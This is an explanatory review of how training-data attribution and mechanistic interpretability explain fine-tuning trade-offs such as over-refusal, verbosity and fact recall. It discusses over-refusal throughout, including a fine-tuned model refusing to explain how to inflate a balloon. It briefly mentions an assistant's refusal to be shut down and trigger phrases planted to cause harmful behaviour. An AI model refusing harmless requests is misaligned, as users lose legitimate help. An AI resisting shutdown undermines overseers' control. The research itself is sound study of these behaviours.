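# Training-data attribution and internal-mechanism explanations of fine-tuning trade-offs

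## What changes during fine-tuning, and what would count as explaining it?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model already trained on a very large body of text. Developers use it to make a general model follow instructions, decline dangerous requests or work in a particular field. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from prompts paired with the responses its developers want. Improving one behaviour often worsens another or changes it in an unwanted way, which is called a fine-tuning trade-off. Two lines of research try to explain such trade-offs. Training-data attribution scores training examples by how much they contributed to the model's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the components inside the network that produce the behaviour.

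### An example: the balloon question

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 1,024 ordinary instructions with responses and 256 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a stock refusal followed by an explanation of what was wrong with the request. The resulting model declined to explain how to blow up a house. It also declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, with an apology and a warning about harm, which is an example of over-refusal, or refusing a harmless request.

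Kim and Kim then trained the same base model on the same requests, deleting the stock sentence but keeping the explanation. The second model gave step-by-step instructions for the balloon and still refused to help with the house. It properly answered 71% of the prompts in XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, up from 39%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

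The first model's refusal can be explained through its training set or through the trained network. The first kind of explanation identifies which examples, or which features of them, taught the model to refuse. The retraining experiment partly provides this, since the two training sets differed in almost nothing but the stock sentence. The second kind identifies which parts of the network now make it answer a question about a balloon with an apology. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) takes this second approach with Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model. The study gave the model harmless tasks with sensitive content, such as translating a sentence about chlorine gas. Refusals of truly harmful requests shared one internal pattern, but the pattern behind over-refusal varied with the task. The study examines the finished model and does not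 cover its training data.

The role of training data in over-refusal is not settled. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Kim and Kim, 2024) reports that models became more prone to over-refusal as they became safer, even when their training data contained no refusal examples, and concludes that refusal examples are not the cause. That conclusion is too strong, because refusal examples can add to over-refusal without being its only source. The paper's results fit this reading, since its improved model still failed to answer 29% of the XSTest-Safe prompts properly. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-refusal rate of 63% for a small Llama model fine-tuned with no safety data, and 84% when safety data made up 40% of the mix.

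### What the training changes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, use the standard loss for SFT. For a training example $z_i$ that consists of a prompt $x$ and a response with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$\text{loss}(z_i) = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big].$$

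Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. The sum includes only the response tokens, not the prompt tokens, so this is a response-only loss. It is low when the model gives each response token a high probability, given the prompt and the response so far.

The wording of the responses therefore matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues point out that safety datasets tend to combine varied prompts with very uniform answers. In one such dataset, only 4.8% of the two-word sequences in the responses were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. A model can lower its loss on such data by learning to open with an apology, and it doesn't need many examples to do so. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making about 5% of the training pairs refusals was often enough to produce safe responses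 to about 95% of toxic prompts.

At each training step, the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Full fine-tuning updates all the parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. A weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. Kim and Kim used QLoRA, a variant that also stores the frozen weights at low numerical precision. Both methods keep the whole learned change in the added matrices, so switching those off restores the base model.

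### The parts of the network

Parameters stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from them afresh for each input. Current language models are nearly all transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, and each token has a vector of activations that passes up the stack. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe one layer as two additions to it:

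$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The term $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$. The attention module, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$, consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and carry information between token positions. The feed-forward layer, $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$, transforms each position separately and often retrieves facts. The equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Because every component adds its output to the same stream, a researcher can treat the stream at any depth as a sum of contributions and study or alter each one separately. A researcher can also look for a direction in the stream, meaning a vector along which some property varies, such as the model's readiness to refuse.

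### Three outcomes and how researchers measure them

Measuring refusal requires both harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe on harmful prompts alone. Researchers count how often the model complies with the harmful requests and how often it declines the harmless ones, such as Liu and colleagues' example, "How can I smash my exam next week?" A second language model usually judges the responses, but the criteria differ between studies. Kim and Kim counted partial refusals and overcautious answers as failures to comply, and their judge agreed well with human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). Maskey and colleagues had their judge sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. Over-refusal rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the most reliable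 evidence comes from contrasts within one study.

Abstention is a related behaviour, in which the model declines to answer a question because nobody could answer it reliably. Luo and colleagues measure it by abstention recall ("recall" in the statistical sense), which is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that always abstained would score 100%, so its behaviour on answerable questions needs to be checked too.

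Verbosity is more than length, because some questions deserve long answers. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, deal with this by writing a minimal sufficient answer for each of 304 prompts that call for brevity. If $L_i$ is the length in characters of the model's response to prompt $i$, and $B_i$ the length of the minimal answer, the excess is

$$\mathrm{YapScore}_i = \max\{0,\; L_i - B_i\}.$$

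One benchmark measures a reply's excess length in characters. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model that replies "Canberra" scores 0, and one that uses 108 characters scores 100. The benchmark takes the median score for each of three kinds of prompt (unclear input, short factual questions, one-line coding tasks) and averages the medians. It does not cover how long an essay should be. Other researchers count output tokens and compare the count with accuracy. *Ministral 3* (2026) does this and reports a trade-off. Adding more long reasoning traces to the SFT data raised scores on science and mathematics benchmarks, but the chat model also began to reflect at excessive length and to backtrack.

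To measure recall of known facts, a researcher must first establish what the model knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked the model each question several times before fine-tuning, each time after a different random set of worked examples. They classed a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did, and discarded the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts that they had kept out of training. In their main experiment, with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

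This last design has an advantage over most tests of refusal and verbosity, which score only a finished model and so cannot establish a trade-off. Establishing one requires comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, or two training runs that differ in one respect.

Most of these measures are also hard to use with influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving a training example slightly more weight. Influence functions need a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and a judge's verdict or a character count does not. Luo and colleagues therefore use the average log-probability that the model gives to suitable abstaining responses on 300 held-out queries as a proxy for the behaviour. The resulting scores explain the proxy, but whether they also explain the behaviour needs to be tested.

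### From data to output

Training data change the parameters, the parameters change the activations, and the activations change the output. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues for a similar chain, in which patterns in the data shape structures inside the model, and these structures determine how it behaves on new inputs. It stresses that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and can then behave differently on other inputs. If this is right, a complete list of influential training examples would not show what the network learned from them.

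In the balloon example, the chain would roughly be that gradient steps on 256 apologies alter the adapter, the altered adapter changes the residual stream when the prompt contains "blow up", and the changed stream makes an apology the likely opening. Kim and Kim have evidence for the last link. When the training data included the stock sentence, the model's probabilities for the first token of its response were more concentrated, on both harmful and harmless-but-alarming prompts. For the earlier links, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) sets out to measure how a single gradient update on one training pair shifts both the model's internal features and its tendency to refuse.

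Observing that several links change together does not show which of them matters. Liu and colleagues found that as the share of safety data grew, the geometry of the residual stream drifted further from that of a model trained without safety data, and false refusals rose. But the added data could have caused both changes separately. Their follow-up provides better evidence. They penalized one kind of distortion in the stream during training, which cut false refusals by more than 35 percentage points, though such a penalty may well alter other things in the network too.

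### Two counterfactuals

Each kind of explanation rests on a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Let $B$ be a behavioural measure, such as the over-refusal rate, and let $\theta(D)$ be the parameters that result from training on dataset $D$. The data account compares the model with one retrained without example $z_i$:

$$\Delta_{\text{data}} = B(\theta(D)) - B(\theta(D \setminus \{z_i\})).$$

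The component account keeps the finished parameters and alters a part $c$ while the model runs:

$$\Delta_{\text{component}} = B(\theta(D)) - B(\theta(D);\; c \text{ altered}).$$

Altering a part can mean deleting its contribution (ablation), replacing that contribution with the one the part makes on another input, or amplifying it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, for example, that amplifying a refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless prompts.

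Retraining can change every parameter, so random differences between runs can be mistaken for an effect of the data. Luo and colleagues keep the order of the training examples fixed across runs for this reason. Altering the finished model avoids this problem, but it can identify parts that refusal depends on even though fine-tuning never changed them. For example, an attention head that has carried information about the words "blow up" since pretraining might be necessary for the balloon refusal but not part of what changed. Explaining the change requires comparing a component's role in the base model with its role in the fine-tuned model.

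Redundancy complicates both training-data attribution and internal-mechanism explanations. If one of 256 apologies is removed from the training data, the model will probably learn the same behavior from the other 255, so each example appears to have no effect on its own even though together they have a large one. Similarly, when one component of the network is removed, later parts may compensate.

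Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, would expect this parallel. They argue that attribution to training data, model components and parts of the input differs mainly in perspective and shares three techniques. The first is perturbation, which includes both retraining without an example and altering an activation. The second uses gradients to estimate the result of a perturbation without carrying it out, as influence functions do for training examples and attribution patching does for activations. The third is linear approximation. Datamodels predict an output by adding up scores for the training examples included, and COAR predicts the effect of removing a set of components by adding up their scores. Shapley values, which help with redundancy by averaging an item's contribution over many subsets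 of the other items, also exist for both training examples and neurons. Zhang and colleagues leave open when the different kinds of attribution support or contradict one another.

Barez and colleagues draw the boundary differently, requiring a mechanistic analysis to engage with the model's internals and to make causal claims through interventions such as ablation. They hold that training-data attribution fails these criteria because it credits behaviour entirely to the data and ignores internal computation. This describes the method's output, a ranked list of examples, better than its calculation, since the gradients in an influence score pass through every layer of the network. Retraining without an example is also a causal intervention by ordinary standards, though on the data rather than the model's internals.

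The two positions are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues classify methods by technique and Barez and colleagues classify them by what the resulting claim is about. An influence score and an ablation result may use similar mathematics, but neither can replace the other. Barez and colleagues still cover data attribution in their survey, because researchers increasingly use mechanistic analysis to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from and then check it against the training data.

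## How does an influence function credit a change to a training example?

The most direct way to learn what one training example did is to delete it and train the model again. Doing this for every example in a fine-tuning set would take thousands of training runs. An influence function instead uses a single trained model to estimate how retraining without an example would change the result. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s to find data points that strongly affect a fitted model, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

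### From extra weight to a score

Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ and $J(\theta)$ the average loss over all $N$ training examples. Ideally, training finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $J$. Now give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)\big].$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

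$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z,\theta^*) = 0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how the average loss curves. Solving for the shift in the parameters gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*).$$

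The parameters matter here only because they affect behaviour. If $f(\theta)$ is the behaviour proxy, the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on it:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*).$$

The last factor, $\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$, is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises, and the minus sign reverses it to give the direction in which extra training on $z$ would push the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement. The parameters move less in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because even a small movement there would harm the fit to the other examples. The first factor, $\nabla f$, measures how strongly the proxy $f$ responds to movement in each direction. An example with a large gradient can still score near zero if the movement it causes leaves $f$ almost unchanged.

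Under this sign convention, used by Luo and colleagues, a positive score means that giving $z$ more weight should raise $f$. Deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$. Conventions differ between papers. For example, if $f$ is a loss instead of a log-probability, helpful examples have negative scores.

### An example with four numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which is the response length it predicts. Training minimises the squared error on four responses of lengths 1, 1, 1 and 5. The best value of $\theta$ is the mean length, so $\theta^* = 2$. Let the proxy be the predicted length, $f(\theta) = \theta$.

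For the response of length 5, the loss is $(\theta-5)^2$, and its gradient at $\theta = 2$ is $-6$. The Hessian of the average loss is 2, and the gradient of $f$ is 1, so the influence is $-1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-6) = 3$. Deleting the example means setting $\epsilon = -\tfrac14$, which gives a predicted fall of 0.75. Retraining on the other three responses, each of length 1, gives $\theta = 1$, so the actual fall is 1.

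The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, and the parameter moves less when curvature is higher. Deleting the 5 removes one of four examples and a quarter of the curvature, so the parameter moves a third further than predicted. For a response of length $y$, the estimate in this model is $(\theta^*-y)/N$ and the true change is $(\theta^*-y)/(N-1)$. The error is much smaller in a larger dataset. With 300 responses of length 1 and 100 of length 5, the mean is still 2, but deleting a single 5 lowers it by 0.00752, compared with a predicted 0.00750.

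The gap shrinks as the dataset grows because one example becomes a smaller share of it, but it does not shrink if the deleted share stays the same. Deleting all 100 of the fives lowers the mean by 1, while their scores add up to a predicted fall of 0.75. This error matters in practice because researchers who study fine-tuning usually delete groups of examples. Deleting one apology among hundreds would have no measurable effect.

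### Choosing the quantity to explain

For refusal, researchers can use the log-probability proxy that Luo and colleagues built for abstention and then adapted to safety. With $M$ queries $x_j$, and a declining response $y_j$ of $T_j$ tokens to each, it is

$$f_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} \frac{\log p_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)}{T_j}.$$

The numerator sums the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, and dividing by $T_j$ stops long responses from dominating. This proxy depends on particular wordings, so it can rise when a model swaps one style of refusal for another. The choice between refusing and answering is also often made in the first few words, but most of the proxy's terms are for later tokens, which the model scores given the start of a refusal. If all the queries are harmful, the proxy doesn't measure over-refusal. A second proxy on harmless prompts would help, since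 examples that raise both may cause a trade-off.

Length needs a different construction. One option is to take short, sufficient answers $b_j$, such as the minimal answers that Borisov and colleagues wrote, and measure how readily the model stops after them:

$$f_{\text{stop}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(\text{end of response} \mid x_j, b_j).$$

A training example that lowers this quantity makes the model more likely to continue. The proxy doesn't measure padding before the answer or how much text follows. Comparing the log-probabilities of a long and a short answer to the same prompt is also a problem, because the long answer has a lower total simply from having more tokens, but averaging over tokens largely removes length from the comparison.

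For facts, a contrast between a right and a wrong answer works better than the right answer alone. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, rank training sentences by their influence on a correct statement minus their influence on an incorrect one. Apart from a rescaling of the gradients, this amounts to the proxy

$$f_{\text{fact}}(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\text{right answer}) - \log p_\theta(\text{wrong answer}),$$

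averaged over the facts of interest. The subtraction cancels whatever an example does for both answers, such as teaching the form of the sentence. But the result depends on the wrong answer. In one of their tests, removing text about Warsaw helped a model to name Prague as the Czech capital, because a competing answer had become weaker. An average can also hide the loss of a few facts behind small gains on many others.

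### Making the inverse Hessian affordable

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store or invert. An older algorithm, LiSSA, approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient by repeated small corrections. It often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and must start again for every new $f$. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023) replaced LiSSA with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which let them study models of up to 52 billion parameters.

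EK-FAC first replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ approximates the Hessian but has no negative curvature, and the small damping term $\lambda I$ makes the sum invertible. The method then ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block would still have 16 trillion entries.

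The next step uses the structure of the gradient. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors: the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its output. If these two vary independently, the block factorises:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying every entry of one small matrix by the whole of another. In the example, $A$ and $S$ have 17 million entries between them, and inverting each separately gives the inverse of the whole block. The independence assumption is only approximate, so EK-FAC corrects for this by keeping the directions (eigenvectors) that $A$ and $S$ define and remeasuring the curvature along each one from gradients.

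For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, the stored matrices take up $M/P + P/M + 1$ times as much memory as the weights. That is three times for a square layer and 5.25 times for the layer above. Fitting them requires passes over data, but only once per model. The method also needs a gradient for every candidate training example. Computing these for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of their corpus and reused each gradient for many queries. SFT datasets are much smaller, so Luo and colleagues could use the full set even to fit the curvature. Both groups computed influence only through the feed-forward layers, which leaves out anything the model learned through its attention weights.

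Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models, and Anthropic's summary of that work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, names fine-tuning as the next step. Two of their findings are still relevant to SFT. First, influence was spread across many sequences. For a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Second, the kind of example that ranked highest changed with model size. When the query was an assistant's refusal to be shut down, the top sequences for an 810-million-parameter model shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", while those for the 52-billion-parameter model shared its theme. One of the latter was a passage in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew to stay.

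### Other ways to score an example

The simplest alternative drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn does this at successive points in training and adds up the results, so it follows the path training took. Zhang and colleagues note that TracIn has the advantage of being able to give different scores to two copies of the same example, which an influence function cannot do. LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their size, so a few examples with very large gradients can't dominate.

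Computing datamodel scores normally requires training a model on many subsets of the data. TRAK estimates them with far fewer training runs by working in a transformed space where the learning problem becomes convex. When Luo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which training examples to edit for a 1-billion-parameter model, choosing them by EK-FAC influence changed abstention more than choosing them by TRAK or gradient similarity.

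Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian in another way. They sample many slightly altered copies of the model around a checkpoint, favouring copies with low training loss. The score is the negative covariance between the loss on the training example and the quantity of interest:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell(z,\theta),\, f(\theta)\big].$$

In the four-number example, copies with a higher $\theta$ have a lower loss on the response of length 5, so the negated covariance is positive. After rescaling for the spread of the samples, it equals 3, the same as the classical influence. The method works at any checkpoint, even before training has converged, but its scores depend on how far the sampled copies may be from the checkpoint.

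### What the estimate measures in a real network

The derivation assumed that training reached a unique minimum. Fine-tuning usually stops earlier, and a large network has many parameter settings that fit the data equally well. Barez and colleagues report that the original form of the influence function performs poorly in practice. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why. They trained several kinds of network, retrained each one 20 times with a different random example missing, and divided the disagreement with the influence estimate into five parts:

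- **Starting point.** Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from the one near the finished model.
- **Damping.** The term $\lambda I$ penalises movement away from the finished parameters.
- **Incomplete training.** Further training on the remaining data keeps improving the fit to that data, which has nothing to do with the deleted example.
- **Linear approximation.** The formula extends a straight line from an infinitesimal change to a full deletion.
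- **Solver error.** The calculation of the inverse is inexact.

The first three dominated in every neural network they tested, and incomplete training mattered most in a small transformer language model. Bae and colleagues do not regard these three as errors. In their view, the formula gives an accurate answer to another question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes the parameters that solve

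$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2.$$

$\theta^s$ denotes the parameters at the end of training, whether or not training had converged. $D_i$ penalises changes in the model's prediction on training example $i$, and the last term penalises large changes in the parameters. With a negative $\epsilon$, the problem is to make the model fit $z$ less well while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

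Influence-function estimates match the proximal response well. Bae and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in test loss for a small feed-forward network that classified handwritten digits. The correlation was −0.55 for retraining from scratch, 0.22 for retraining from the finished parameters, and 0.98 for the proximal response. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81.

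This result supports the mathematics but weakens the usual interpretation of a score. Explaining a fine-tuning trade-off requires knowing how the model would have turned out without the example, whereas the proximal response describes a small edit to the trained model. Grosse and colleagues expect such a local measure to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a new circuit. The curvature term still seems useful because, according to *Steering by Influence* (2026), it favours examples with a specific effect on the concept under study over examples that disturb the model broadly.

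### Do the scores find the right examples?

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did not work in most of the settings they tried. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on data whose origin they knew, then checked whether the top-ranked training example for each test response was of the expected kind. They tested LiSSA, DataInf (a faster approximation) and the gradient dot product. They compared these with representation similarity, which ignores gradients and finds training examples whose final-layer activations resemble those of the test response.

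In one task, the training set mixed 20 harmful examples with ordinary instructions, and the test response was harmful. With 20 ordinary examples, LiSSA ranked a harmful example first in 95% of cases for Llama-2. With 230 ordinary examples, LiSSA did so in 0.3% of cases, DataInf in 7%, and representation similarity in 98%. Results were similar on the other tasks, except for arithmetic problems, where every method scored above 90%. When five different trigger phrases could each cause harmful behaviour, influence methods matched the trigger in 26% to 43% of cases for Llama-2, and representation similarity matched it in every case.

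Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. The first is approximation error. They argue that the Hessian of a LoRA-tuned model has low rank, so its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and adds almost nothing to a dot product of gradients. The second is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence, and the accuracy of the scores fluctuated during training. The third, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmful data and on harmless data moved its parameters the same distance (0.13) from their starting point, but the model complied with 91% of harmful requests after training on the harmful data and under 1% after training on the harmless data.

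The second reason agrees with Bae and colleagues, but the other two are weaker. A low-rank Hessian can still have strong curvature in a few directions, and training gradients lie largely in those directions, so the inverse may matter there. The experiments also left out EK-FAC and ran LiSSA for only 10 steps. The third reason considers only how far the parameters move, but two movements of equal length can have opposite effects on $f$ depending on their direction, which the factor $\nabla f$ accounts for.

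The tests assume that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the test response, which favours representation similarity because it selects examples by resemblance. But Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected, and on two of three datasets, those selected by representation similarity produced better models. Their negative result therefore doesn't depend entirely on the labels.

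Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the search harder in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then repeated the test with safe refusals of toxic prompts added to the ordinary data. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve for Llama-3.2-1B, where 1 is perfect. WildGuard is a safety classifier that does no attribution.

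| Method | Ordinary data only | Safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |

All four similarity and attribution methods often mistook refusals of toxic requests for compliance, because the two share a topic and a style. A study of refusal has to tell these two kinds of example apart. Representation similarity's score also fell, from 0.99 to 0.59 with Llama-3.1-8B, so its success in Li and colleagues' experiments does not carry over to harder data.

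Attribution did better on facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training evidence with false ones, so that word overlap no longer revealed the answer. With Pythia-1B, LESS placed 50% of the supporting examples in its top 50 and EK-FAC 47%, compared with 38% for representation similarity and 31% for BM25, a standard keyword search. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, gradient similarity and representation similarity tied at 63%. When used to choose fine-tuning data, LESS did no better than random selection on any of three tasks and took about 11 times as much computation.

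Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test in November 2026, on pretraining rather than SFT. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that showed a chosen property. They kept only the test items that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, so the removed sentences were known to matter. All three methods tended to score these sentences higher, on average, than the rest of the corpus. The 10 top-scoring sentences were much less reliable. With the best method, up to 86% of them were removed sentences for one grammatical construction, but only 30% for reflexive pronouns and at most 35% for facts. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, was the most consistent method, and gradient similarity was the weakest.

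Some of the apparent mistakes may be real influences. For the sentence "the boy hurt himself", a training sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but could still help. For facts, two-thirds of the top 10 mentioned only one of the two relevant names, for example Paris without France. Removing such sentences can show whether they contribute. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Dai and colleagues that did this for 15 grammatical phenomena. Deleting the most influential of the indirectly related sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting the same number of randomly chosen sentences.

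Luo and colleagues applied the same kind of control to SFT, with less success. In four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they deleted or double-weighted the 2.5% of examples at either end of the EK-FAC ranking and retrained. The effects on abstention were unstable, not consistently better than those of random selection, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the responses in those same examples, however, changed abstention strongly. The examples at the ends of the ranking did affect abstention, but their scores did not predict the effect of deleting them.

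## How is a change traced to components inside the model?

An influence score links a training example to a behaviour but does not identify which part of the network now works differently. Suppose a model writes longer answers after SFT. To find the part responsible, a researcher first runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and compares their activations to find a candidate, such as a direction, an attention head or a layer. The researcher then alters the candidate while the model runs and measures answer length again. Accuracy, fluency and anything else the alteration might disturb must also be measured, because an alteration that shortens answers by making the model incoherent does not show that the candidate controls length.

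### Directions

A common way to find a candidate direction is difference-in-means. The researcher collects prompts that lead to long answers and similar prompts that lead to short ones, and records the residual stream $h$ at a fixed layer and token position. Averaging each group and subtracting gives

$$r = \bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert},$$

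where $\hat r$ has the same direction as $r$ but a length of 1. Two interventions can then test the direction. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along it, and steering adds more of it:

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\hat r.$$

Suppose a toy model's residual stream holds only two numbers, and its mean activation is (3, 5) before long answers and (3, 1) before short ones. The difference is (0, 4), so the unit direction is (0, 1). On one prompt, the fine-tuned model's activation is (3, 4). Its dot product with the direction is 4, so ablation gives (3, 4) − 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 0). If the later layers turn an activation $(h_1, h_2)$ into a length score of $10h_1 + 20h_2$ words, ablation reduces the score from 110 to 30 and doesn't change anything that depends only on the first number.

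If the base model's activation on this prompt was (3, 1), its score was 50, so fine-tuning added only 60 of the 80 words that ablation removed. The other 20 were already in the base model's score because of this direction. Setting the second number to 1, its value in the base model, instead of 0 would isolate the change from fine-tuning.

The best-known result of this method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found that refusal depended largely on one direction in each of 13 chat models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction affects refusal. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a model can represent a request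 as harmful without refusing it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 11 sets of prompts, covering refusals on safety grounds, requests too incomplete to answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, and over-refusal. Each set gave its own direction. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean they were identical, and some pairs were almost unrelated. Steering along any of them still made the models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. At the strengths reported, most directions produced refusals to over 90% of both kinds of prompt, which could hide differences between them, but the trade-off was also similar across directions at weaker strengths. A single direction can therefore control how often a model refuses and still be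 a poor description of how it comes to refuse.

### Patching between two checkpoints

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had in another run. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the usual form with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried enough information to change the answer.

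To study fine-tuning, researchers can run the same prompt through the base and fine-tuned models and copy activations from one to the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes replacing the base model's activations with those from the fine-tuned model. If the base model then shows the new behaviour, the copied activations are sufficient to produce it. Copying activations from the base model into the fine-tuned one tests whether the changed activations are necessary for the new behaviour.

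In one experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model, along a small set of directions where the two models' activations differed most, raised the base model's accuracy from 36.3% to 73.0%. In a related test, 16 such directions at layer 18 recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance, a figure that includes what the base model could already do. Copying the fine-tuned model's coordinates in "Fourier planes", which describe periodic structure in the activations, raised accuracy only to 37.3%, so this structure accounted for little of the gain even though it looked meaningful.

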